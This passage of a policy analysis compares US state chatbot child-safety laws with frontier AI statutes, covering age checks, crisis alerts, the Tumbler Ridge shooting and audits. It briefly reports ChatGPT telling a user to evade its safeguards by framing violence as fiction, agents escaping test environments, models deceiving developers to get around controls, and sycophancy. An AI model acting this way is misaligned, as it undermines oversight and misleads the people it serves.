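An adult wrongly flagged as a minor may appeal, but a 15-year-old given the adult version has every reason to keep quiet. A company that judged its age predictor by appeals would therefore conclude that the predictor was too strict. California's proposed rules partly address this by requiring a way to report that a user is a minor.

The rules also give an example of acceptable performance, in which a method may mistake up to 2% of 14- and 15-year-olds, 8% of 16-year-olds and 15% of 17-year-olds for adults, with lower limits for younger children. If the 100,000 minors in the illustration were spread evenly from 14 to 17, up to 6,750 could be mistaken for adults, so a predictor that misclassified 10,000 would not meet the standard in the example. These figures are an illustration in a draft, not measurements or fixed limits. The example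 sets no limit on how many adults a company may mistake for children.

### What official tests have measured

Public testing of age checks has focused on software that estimates age from faces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six such programs in 2024. On visa photographs, it reported an average error of 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in its 2014 tests. A program with an error of that size cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Error rates were almost always higher for women's faces than for men's.

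Companies often add a margin for error to selfie-based age checks. They might accept a selfie alone only from people who look at least 25, and ask everyone else for stronger evidence. Few minors will pass, but many adults in their early twenties will have to show a document.

Australia's government commissioned its Age Assurance Technology Trial to prepare for the under-16 social media rule. The final report, published in August 2025, concluded that age checks were feasible but that no single method suited every service. It found that facial estimation with a cut-off of 16 wrongly rejected 8.5% of 16-year-olds and 2.6% of 17-year-olds. Error rates fell quickly for ages further from the cut-off. With a cut-off of 18, as in the American chatbot laws, the people most at risk of wrongful rejection would be the youngest adults, many of them students.

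These results provide little evidence about systems like OpenAI's, which infer age from behaviour. A teenager who learns that school topics and after-school use can mark her as a minor can change how she uses ChatGPT, whereas her face changes slowly. SB 976's proposed rules would help by requiring companies to publish measured error rates. It is uncertain whether a chatbot operator that uses those rules through Adam's Law would also have to publish its error rates.

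### What the checks cost users

The California Department of Justice estimates that age assurance will cost operators with the largest user bases an average of $82,707 in the first year, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. It found no cost to consumers. That may be right financially, but users also lose privacy and access.

Each adult whom a predictor wrongly flags as a minor may have to send someone a selfie or an ID, which in the illustration could mean up to 45,000 people. In October 2025, the messaging platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a customer service contractor may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about age. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* cites that breach in explaining why lawmakers have begun moving age checks from individual services to operating systems and app stores.

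Deleting images quickly limits the damage from a breach. If Persona follows its seven-day rule for ChatGPT, a thief could steal at most about a week's worth. But concentrating checks in a few firms means that one breach could affect the users of many services. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about identity data accumulating with such vendors, and that Wisconsin's governor vetoed an age verification bill over privacy.

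Document checks exclude people without a valid document. Anthropic's identity check, for example, does not accept expired IDs, temporary paper IDs, student cards or digital driving licences. California's proposed ban on making ID the only option would help these people, though a selfie check may misjudge the age of a 19-year-old who looks 16.

Anonymity is harder to preserve. An adult might want to ask a chatbot about an abusive partner or an illness without first showing a passport, even to a contractor that promises to delete it. Outside Italy, OpenAI usually lets an adult who declines the check stay in the teenage version. Anthropic has no teenage version. Its users objected when it expanded its checks in summer 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*.

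Some users will avoid age checks. After Louisiana and other states required them for pornography, researchers found that some people used virtual private networks to hide their location and others moved to sites that ignored the law. Tech Policy Press warns that children could likewise turn to foreign chatbots, or to open models that run on their own computers with few safeguards.

### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

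American courts once treated most compulsory age checks online as unconstitutional. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld one, 6–3, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The Texas law applies to websites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. These sites must verify that visitors are adults, using government identification or transaction records. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade group for the pornography industry, argued that the requirement burdened adults' right to see lawful material.

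The majority agreed that the law burdened adults, but considered the burden incidental. The Court had long held that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and the majority reasoned that this power includes requiring proof of age. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The dissenters wanted strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

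The *Paxton* ruling clearly helps a state defend age checks for a chatbot that sells sexual role-play, but it helps much less with a general-purpose assistant. Most of what an assistant writes is not obscene, even for minors, and in 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let California treat violent video games like pornography. New York's second law keeps chatbots from offering opinions or expressing feelings to adults who have not passed an age check, and a court could easily decide that *Paxton* does not cover that restriction. New York might answer that the law regulates a product's design, or that chatbot output is not protected speech, but no higher court has settled either point.

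Lower courts have not finally settled whether a state can require companies to estimate users' ages. When the Ninth Circuit largely upheld SB 976, it treated the age assurance requirement as outside the case, according to Biometric Update's *California seeks input on bill applying age assurance rules to social media*. Its March 2026 decision on the design code also left the question open. TikTok, Meta and Google brought their own challenge to SB 976 in 2025. If they defeat its age standard, Adam's Law will lose the test it borrows for users without a signal.

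The device signal may be easier to defend than an age check in the chatbot itself. An adult answers one question when setting up a phone, shows no document and can then use every app. This burden is far smaller than the one the Court accepted in the Texas case, although it applies to far more speech.

### Do age checks also screen for dangerous users?

A model that can find software flaws or help with work on dangerous viruses is useful to both legitimate researchers and attackers, so a frontier developer may also want to verify users' identities before giving them full access. If age laws had already led the developer to build the necessary identity system, those laws would have contributed to frontier safety.

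The best evidence of overlap is that Persona provides both ChatGPT's age checks and Claude's identity checks, as Biometric Update reports in *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may face an ID check when they try to use "certain capabilities", or for reasons of platform integrity, safety or compliance. It does not name cybersecurity or biology. A spokesperson said the checks applied to a small number of cases that looked fraudulent or abusive.

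Anthropic uses Yoti mainly to check a person's age and Persona to check who they are. Data from the identity system seems to help enforce the age limit, but not the other way round. A passport shows both age and identity, and another version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists use by under-18s among the reasons for banning an account after verification.

OpenAI also has separate identity-check programmes. Since 2025 it has asked some developers for government ID before they can use certain advanced models through its API, and in 2026 it introduced identity checks for people who want fuller access to its models for cybersecurity work. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's age checks does not connect them with either programme. There is no public evidence that a frontier developer uses age-check results to decide who may use dangerous capabilities.

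The two tasks also require different data. A good age check collects as little as possible and deletes it quickly, whereas a developer screening for dangerous users needs to know who someone is, where they work and whether it has banned them before, and has to keep some of that information. A cryptographic proof that a user is over 18 doesn't help with this screening, because most people who might misuse a model to attack a hospital's computers are adults.

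The law may also keep age checks separate from systems that screen users for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) notes that California's proposed rules would tightly limit the use of age data. Read literally, they would stop a company from using an ID it had collected under SB 976 to vet the same person for access to a cybersecurity model, though the company could ask for the ID again under a separate process. Age laws may therefore make ID requests more familiar to users and bring more business to firms like Persona without giving developers a ready-made system for screening dangerous users.

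## Conversation records, alerts and reports

A company can check a user's age with data that it deletes within days, but to recognise a teenager in crisis it has to keep and analyse conversations, because the signs may appear over weeks. Some laws therefore push chatbot companies to read and store what young people write, while others push them to delete it or not use it.

### What the company holds

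The largest record is the text of the user's messages and the model's replies. Classifiers add flags that label a message with a category, such as self-harm, and often a confidence score. The 377 self-harm flags cited in the Raines' complaint are an example. Account data includes an email address, an age bracket and any link to a parent's account. Many assistants also have a memory of earlier conversations.

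Adam's Law switches memory off by default for minors, but the company can still store their conversations because the law defines memory as the use of past conversations in future ones. The definition also excludes information "necessary to ensure the child's safety". An assistant might be unable to ask a 15-year-old about last week's quarrel while the company's software still tracks signs of self-harm across the same conversations.

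| Record | Reasons to keep or read it | Limits on keeping or using it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Detecting suicidal talk; preserving some self-harm records; lawsuits | COPPA for under-13s; data protection law; Adam's Law's limits on use |
| Classifier flags | Showing an auditor or court how the crisis protocol worked | The same laws, when a flag is tied to an account |
| Account data | Reaching a linked parent | Rules on deleting data from age checks |
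| Memory | Recognising a risk that builds up slowly | Off by default for minors in California, with the safety exception |

### Duties to count, report and preserve

COPPA bars companies from keeping data about children under 13 indefinitely, and the GDPR lets them keep personal data only as long as they need it. Adam's Law also limits how companies use older teenagers' data, but its safety exception makes scanning a 15-year-old's messages for signs of crisis much easier to justify than training a model on them.

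By contrast, California's SB 243 requires operators to report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting July 1, 2027. Each report must give the number of times the operator referred users to crisis services in the preceding calendar year and describe its protocols. The office must post data from the reports on its website, according to Health Law Advisor's *Novel AI laws target companion AI and mental health*. The reports contain no personal information, but the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that operators will need logging systems to count referrals accurately.

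According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier draft would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second number would have given some information about the model's behaviour. Lawmakers replaced both with the count of referrals.

American law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it. OpenAI sends its reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which reviews them and passes them to the police. According to OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting*, a report may include the illegal material and information about the user and the victim. The company filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The number of offenders is probably much lower, because several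 reports can concern the same user or file.

A lawsuit can override a company's normal deletion schedule. Once a company reasonably expects someone to sue, American law requires it to keep relevant evidence, and a judge can order it to keep more. In 2025, a federal magistrate judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted.

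### A 15-year-old in crisis

Suppose that in autumn 2027 a 15-year-old in California uses a general-purpose assistant that counts as a companion chatbot, and her account is linked to her mother's.

| When | What happens | What the company must do | What it reports to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | She mentions poor sleep and avoiding her friends | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| Week 3 | She says she has had thoughts of suicide | Refer her to a crisis service | One referral |
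| Week 5 | The company decides there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm | Refer her again; alert her mother or connect her to a helpline | A second referral |
| Later | The company learns from her conversations that she has seriously harmed herself | Tell a parent, if practicable, and preserve the records | Nothing further, unless it makes another referral |

The company may store the messages from week 1, but no crisis protocol law requires it to respond to them. Peart and colleagues found that most of the models they tested handled similar scattered remarks poorly.

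In week 5, Adam's Law gives the company a choice between alerting the mother and giving the girl a streamlined way to reach the 988 crisis line or an equivalent. Senator Padilla's summary of the law, published by the California State Senate, instead describes notice to a parent as a requirement when there is a credible threat. The company has no duty to alert the mother if doing so could put the girl at risk of serious harm, for example because she has described violence at home. If it does alert the mother, it must tell the girl. The law does not require the company to call the police.

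The choice affects what evidence the company must keep. If it alerts the mother, it must keep for three years any conversations that indicate a risk of self-harm, which clearly include those from week 3 and might include those from week 1. Connecting the girl to a helpline does not by itself trigger this duty, so a company worried about lawsuits has a reason to prefer the helpline. The duty does apply once the company knows from her conversations that she has seriously harmed herself.

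The company's 2028 report would include the two referrals but not the girl's age or what happened to her, so a reader could not tell whether they concerned one girl or two adults.

The mother could request a copy of her daughter's data under California's consumer privacy law without suing. In a lawsuit, the family could also seek the flags, their timestamps, any notes by human reviewers and the record of the alert. Unlike the messages alone, these records would help show what the company knew in week 3.

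Police and other government agencies can also demand records of users' conversations. OpenAI received 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, compared with 75 in the previous six months. It had disclosed data in response to 62 of those 75, but to only one of ten emergency requests, according to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*.

### How a flag becomes an alert

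OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag accounts or conversations. Trained staff then read the flagged messages in context and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, or ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

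When a conversation involves self-harm, ChatGPT offers crisis resources. If the software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager, OpenAI may alert a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's. The parent receives only the information needed to keep the teenager safe and cannot read the conversations.

Smaller companies may do much less, as Australia's regulator found when it questioned four companion companies.

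OpenAI's parental alerts did poorly in an outside test. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. The testers received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. ChatGPT also missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals the testers thought it should have made across the mental health conditions they tested.

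OpenAI objected that account linking takes several hours to activate and that the testers had not waited long enough. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

The test also suggests that OpenAI's alerts depend on accumulated history. The 48-hour deletion rule that lawmakers dropped from Adam's Law might therefore have protected children's privacy but made such alerts rarer. Still, an explicit statement about suicide should trigger an alert without weeks of context.

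Another California bill proposed a much stricter procedure. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the chatbot would stop replying after a credible expression of crisis until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation and decided what to do. This would guarantee human review, but it might leave a teenager in crisis waiting without a reply.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

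OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). Software had detected the account and human reviewers had examined it, but they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was then the threshold for a referral. The shooter later used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

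The letter also says that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago", after consulting experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers no longer needed to see a target, means and time before referring a case. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June account under the new protocol. The timing implies that OpenAI changed its criteria before the shooting but apparently did not apply the new criteria to an account it had already banned.

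Solomon then asked OpenAI to re-examine messages it had flagged over the previous year, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. He also asked experts at the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new protocol. OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Sam Altman apologised to the town in the spring. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

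Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. On October 30 it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations that fixate on violence, and that it would limit practical information about weapons for teenagers even when they showed no violent intent. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that adults will also get less detail about past mass attacks, so a failure involving one young user will change the model's answers for adults too.

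OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company did not break the total down by place or outcome or give a figure for an earlier quarter, although it linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that had made a difference. The total shows that OpenAI now alerts the police regularly. Without data on outcomes, nobody outside the company can tell how many referrals prevented violence and how many sent police to the homes of people who were only writing fiction.

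### Who gets to read the logs

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). OpenAI also asked a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner requiring the company to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

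In the California cases, which include suits by survivors and witnesses, OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep the chat logs secret. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the logs as a whole and ordered them released on December 8 with narrow redactions. Conversations containing advice on explosives and other weapons would be withheld. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law restricting disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. If other judges agree, people suing over someone else's conversations will face one less obstacle.

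Corley even rejected the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She reasoned that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". The ruling makes it easier for the public to judge OpenAI's conduct, but it also means that a troubled teenager's private messages can become part of a public court record.

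### Would teenagers stop talking?

Young people may confide in a chatbot because no adult is listening. Some may keep quiet if they learn that a stranger could review their messages or a parent could receive an alert. Adam's Law requires operators to warn children with linked accounts about possible alerts. This warning is fair to the children, but it may discourage those who most fear a parent's reaction from confiding.

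Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* acknowledges that governments and companies have used child safety to weaken privacy, but doubts that safety and privacy must always conflict.

There is little evidence that teenagers stop mentioning self-harm to a chatbot when their parents could be alerted. A company could compare how often teenagers mention it before and after they link a parent's account, but the figures OpenAI released in October do not allow that comparison. Sewell Setzer's therapist did not know he used Character.AI, so a teenager can clearly keep chatbot use from a professional, but we cannot tell from this what Sewell would have done if the app had alerted his parents.

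There is better evidence that people evade monitoring. The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account after OpenAI banned her first. The Canadian Press also cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. Even more simply, a teenager can register as an adult. When the Youth AI Safety Institute tried this, ChatGPT never moved its test accounts to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13. Alerts could therefore lead some of the teenagers most at risk to use the version with the fewest protections.

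### Could these records help with frontier safety incidents?

Some of the systems companies have built to detect teenagers in crisis could also support the incident reports that SB 53 requires, particularly reports of misuse. The same software, reviewers and stored conversations can reveal a user seeking help with a weapon. The "tactical advice and operational guidance" that Corley withheld from the Tumbler Ridge logs is a small-scale example of a danger that frontier AI laws address.

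These systems would be much less useful when an AI agent breaks out of a test environment. No child would be talking to the agent, so a classifier trained to recognise suicidal language would have nothing to detect. Investigators would need records of the agent's commands, the passwords and systems it could reach, and the safeguards in place.

The numbers companies must publish are even less useful. Suppose 10,000 conversations a year warrant a crisis referral, and a chatbot makes the referral in 7,500 of them. If an improved model makes it in 9,500 the next year, the count reported to California rises by 2,000, which looks like a growing problem even though the chatbot has become safer. The count also omits missed cases and anything harmful the model said. California's abandoned plan to count how often the chatbot was the one to bring up suicide would have been a better precedent for incident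 reporting, because it would have measured what the system did.

OpenAI's planned Community Safety Report may offer more. The company says the first edition, due in early 2027, will explain how it detects and investigates violence and will include data and anonymised examples. But OpenAI will choose the examples, and it may prefer to leave out the failures a regulator would want to study.

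## Whether the child safety route helps or distorts frontier AI governance

Adam's Law and the American frontier AI laws require some of the same companies to assess risks and answer to outsiders, but the dangers they cover are very different. The table compares the text of Adam's Law, as reproduced by CalMatters, with the three frontier statutes. The texts of those statutes come from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in the AGORA database of AI laws, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. The Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

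| | Adam's Law | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Anyone offering a companion chatbot in California, with a few exceptions; most duties apply only if minors may use it | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
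| Harms | Physical, financial or severe psychological harm to a child; serious privacy intrusions; unlawful discrimination | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Before or at release | Risk assessment and reasonable measures against the risks it identifies | Published summary of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
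| Outside audit | By January 2029, then every two years | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Incident reports to the state | None | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $5,000 per affected child if negligent; $15,000 if intentional | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as the RAISE Act |
| Lawsuits by injured people | Yes, over some violations | No | No | No |
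| Start | Age checks in January 2027; most duties in July 2027 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits in 2028 |

### Where Adam's Law is stricter and what it leaves out

The frontier laws mostly let developers set their own standards. Under SB 53, a large developer publishes a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous and what it will do if so. The attorney general can penalise the developer for breaking its own framework, but the statute sets no limit on acceptable risk. Adam's Law is more prescriptive because it requires an operator to take reasonable measures against the fourteen listed behaviours, even if its own assessment omits them.

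Violations of Adam's Law can also cost far more than violations of SB 53. At $5,000 per child, the maximum penalty for a negligent violation that affects 200 children is $1 million, the same as the maximum for a violation of SB 53. Under these two statutes alone, a company with many young users could pay more for leaving memory on by mistake than for failing to report that it had lost control of a model and someone had died.

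The frontier laws require more disclosure than the child safety laws. SB 53 makes large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, whereas Adam's Law lets operators keep their assessments internal. Illinois requires developers to publish the auditor's report with redactions, while California requires operators to publish only a high-level summary of theirs.

Adam's Law does not cover how a company uses its models internally. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risk from internal use and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. They must also explain how they protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters a thief could copy to obtain the model. SB 53 protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, and Adam's Law has no equivalent.

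Adam's Law also omits cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It overlaps slightly with these concerns because it requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from encouraging a child to physically harm others. That rule would cover a chatbot that urged a 16-year-old to build a bomb, but not one that helped a 40-year-old build one.

However, the frontier laws do not cover everything that Adam's Law leaves out. They usually count an incident as reportable only if someone has died or been injured.

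| Event | Adam's Law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A 15-year-old dies after months of conversations with an assistant | The company may have to preserve the conversations, but does not report to the state | No report |
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt | No duty | No report |
| An agent escapes a test environment and reads a stranger's files | No duty | Report only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |
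| A model gives expert help with a pathogen that kills 60 people | No duty | Report within 15 days, or sooner to the relevant authority if more lives are in imminent danger |

The third event resembles what Anthropic told investors about its models. Since the company said it had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight, SB 53 probably did not require a report. New York and Illinois use the same definition. These incidents can go unreported because of how legislators wrote the frontier laws, not because of child safety law.

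### Would testing for children's safety protect anyone else?

Danny Weiss, the child safety advocate who compared AI products to car seats, preferred the original version of AB 1064, which would have required developers to have their products audited for safety, according to Transformer. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, favours designing for safety from the start because it can also address unforeseen risks. She argues that adults would benefit too, because they are as vulnerable to manipulation and persuasion as children.

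Her argument works well for flattery, since experiments have found that AI flattery influences adults. The ITIF, a technology policy think tank, disagrees in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), calling sycophancy a scapegoat. It cites a study in *Science* in which people preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice, and concludes that users are most likely to enjoy affirming language. But if people prefer bad advice when it flatters them, competition for users will not solve the problem, and that is a reason to regulate sycophancy.

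The argument is much harder to extend to weapons. A tester can measure flattery by watching how a model treats ordinary users. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires biologists who can judge its answers and people who will try hard to get past its safeguards. A company could become very good at testing for flattery without learning much about how to test for weapons risks.

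Frontier developers also tested regularly before these laws. SB 53's findings state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. Child safety rules seem to have improved testing more at companies that did not test regularly, such as Snap and some of the companion companies that Australia questioned. But these companies mostly build products on other developers' models, so their better testing does little to reduce catastrophic risk.

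Tests of long conversations may be an exception. Hinduja wants the law to require safety tests that continue well past the opening exchanges. An agent that works on a task for days could also drift away from its instructions, so methods developed for teenagers' conversations could plausibly help find failures in agents, though this has not yet been shown.

### An auditing industry

The best evidence for the child safety route concerns audits. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2030, according to the California Legislature's bill history. The California State Assembly explained that the late start would give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow, but lawmakers later removed the requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that New York's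 legislators also dropped audits from the RAISE Act.

California gave up on auditing frontier developers for catastrophic risk, but a year later it required audits of those that offer companion chatbots to children.

Newsom signed a related bill, AB 1405, the day before Adam's Law. It creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From January 2029, only registered auditors may conduct audits that assess whether a company's controls for an AI system comply with state law. They may not audit their own work, and their reports must disclose anything they could not assess. These rules would also apply to frontier audits if California ever required them. CIO Dive reported that Newsom also signed SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law.

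Supporters of the child safety route hope for this kind of shared capacity. Once several firms have audited AI companies under Adam's Law, opponents of a frontier audit will find it harder to argue that no one can do the work.

Child safety deserves only part of the credit, however. Adam's Law will give registered auditors more work, but it did not create the register. AB 1405 was already before the legislature in 2025, months before Adam's Law was introduced as a one-sentence bill. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported that the responsible state agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the 2025 version of AB 1405.

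The first audits may also follow looser rules than either law seems to require. They are due by January 1, 2029, the day auditor registration becomes compulsory, so a company that finishes its audit in 2028 can hire an unregistered auditor. And because AB 1405 passed, the longer and stricter version of the audit section in Adam's Law almost certainly won't apply.

Illinois will start earlier, with yearly frontier audits from January 2028. Its audit clause shares several long phrases with the one in Adam's Law, including the restrictions a company may place on auditors' note-taking and copying. Illinois legislators passed their bill three months before California settled its final wording, so California's drafters may have borrowed from it, or both states may have used an earlier source. Either way, the influence does not seem to have run from child safety law to frontier law.

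The two audits also require different expertise. Illinois auditors must have experience employing or hiring specialists in frontier model safety. Under AB 1405, licensed accountants can satisfy many of the rules by following their own profession's standards. An accounting firm could learn a lot about a developer's record-keeping and chain of command from Adam's Law audits but still be unable to judge whether a model can break into a power company's network.

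Adam's Law lets an operator reuse an audit done for another law if its scope is "substantially similar". An Illinois audit of catastrophic risks would not meet that test. But a developer could hire the same firm for both audits, and the firm could reuse some of its evidence about who makes decisions and how the developer records them.

Child safety and frontier AI laws overlap less in their regulators than in their auditors. Frontier developers report incidents to California's emergency office, to a new office in New York's financial services department, and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. The chatbot laws rely mainly on attorneys general and other prosecutors. Those lawyers may learn from child safety cases how to obtain and interpret an AI company's records, which would help them enforce frontier laws too. But California's emergency office receives no reports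 under Adam's Law, so the officials there who would receive a report about an escaped model will learn nothing from that law.

### Public support

Transformer cites polls in which 90% of Americans wanted Congress to prioritize protecting children from AI harms over growth in the technology sector, and 78% of people in Britain wanted safety checks on AI products before children could use them. Neither figure measures support for laws on catastrophic risk.

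Judging by a rough comparison of votes, legislators can agree on frontier safety without a child safety argument, at least in a state where the largest developers are not based. Illinois passed its frontier law, the only one of the three with audits, by 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to the software company Airia (2026). In California, Adam's Law passed the Senate 39 to 0, while SB 53's final vote there was 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

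Public support also did not keep Newsom from vetoing the strictest child safety bill, AB 1064, in 2025. He had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, in 2024, as *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025) describes. In both cases he signed a milder bill the following year.

### Companies can leave by excluding minors

Adam's Law is severely limited as a foundation for frontier oversight because its duties depend on who uses the chatbot. Anthropic bars under-18s from Claude, so it needs no child safety assessment or audit, but SB 53 applies to it regardless of its users' ages. Frontier oversight built on the child safety audits would therefore leave out one of the leading developers.

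Other developers could follow. Those with many student users will probably stay, but regulators have little leverage when a company can escape an audit requirement by changing its terms of service and checking ages.

Age restrictions may be acceptable to a child safety advocate, because a chatbot that children cannot use will not harm them. Such restrictions make less sense as a way to control catastrophic risks, because a model's ability to find flaws in a hospital's software does not depend on its users' age.

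### Do narrow rules use up the political momentum?

Soon after the Raines sued OpenAI, the AI policy writer Leicht argued in *AI & Child Safety* that narrow fixes such as age limits and special modes for children would fail. He expected developers to support these fixes to relieve the pressure for broader regulation. He wants legislators to use public concern about child safety to address how capable, persuasive AI systems should treat suggestible users of any age. He would have governments set safety goals and license private organisations to work out the details, though he is unsure what the final policy should be.

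His prediction that children would get around the rules has some support from the outside test of ChatGPT for Teens and from Australia's experience with social media accounts. His fear that children will move to worse chatbots has less evidence behind it.

Leicht also warned that once a narrow rule exists, a developer can answer any complaint by saying that the system worked and that the child, the parents or the school was at fault. OpenAI used a similar argument against the Raines in November 2025, before either of California's chatbot laws had taken effect, so companies do not need a narrow statute to make it. Adam's Law leaves families free to sue for product liability, but a jury might treat compliance with the law as a sign that the company was careful.

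His most important prediction was that a narrow child safety policy would capture the political momentum. This has not happened so far at the state level. After California passed SB 243, New York completed the RAISE Act. The governor signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with a stricter law. In September, Jerry McNerney, the sponsor of SB 813, justified that bill by citing AI's potential risks to humanity, CIO Dive reported.

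Leicht was mainly hoping for federal law, however, and Congress's actions fit his prediction better. In June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act, a package of online safety bills for children that includes chatbot provisions, according to the ITIF. Congress has not enacted a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, but it had not done so before the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths either, so this is weak evidence that child safety displaced such a law.

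### Coding agents and unmonitored models

Dean Ball supports a child safety law, but a simpler one than California's. In Hyperdimensional, he proposes that large AI companies detect or verify minors' ages, restrict some content for them and offer parental controls.

Ball conjectures that even good rules will push some children towards services their parents cannot see. Suppose a father uses ChatGPT's parental controls to stop it from writing his daughter's essays. She then finds a foreign website that runs an openly available model and uses it to write them. Her father can no longer see or limit what she does, and the site may have no safeguards. Ball still thinks legislators should act, as long as they recognise this drawback. Hinduja makes a similar prediction about bans.

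Ball also wrote early in 2026 that he knew of no online child safety advocate who had said anything about coding agents, which he considered the most interesting trend in AI. He imagines a teenager using one to break into a school's network and steal exam answers. The child would be endangering other people with an AI capability that is also a concern in frontier laws. Adam's Law does not address this well, because a coding tool that cannot meet social needs or sustain a relationship is not a companion chatbot, and helping a child to hack is not one of the fourteen behaviours.

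This is good evidence that child safety laws can overlook important risks, but it does not show that the laws prevented anyone else from addressing those risks. The lawsuits have already gone further than the statutes, since Iowa's complaint against OpenAI also covers agents.

Broader definitions would instead risk covering too many companies. Ball noted that the ballot measure from OpenAI and Common Sense Media seemed to cover start-ups that make coding agents mainly for businesses.

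### Where the patchwork is

Miles Brundage's worry about a patchwork of laws applies much more to the chatbot statutes than to the frontier ones.

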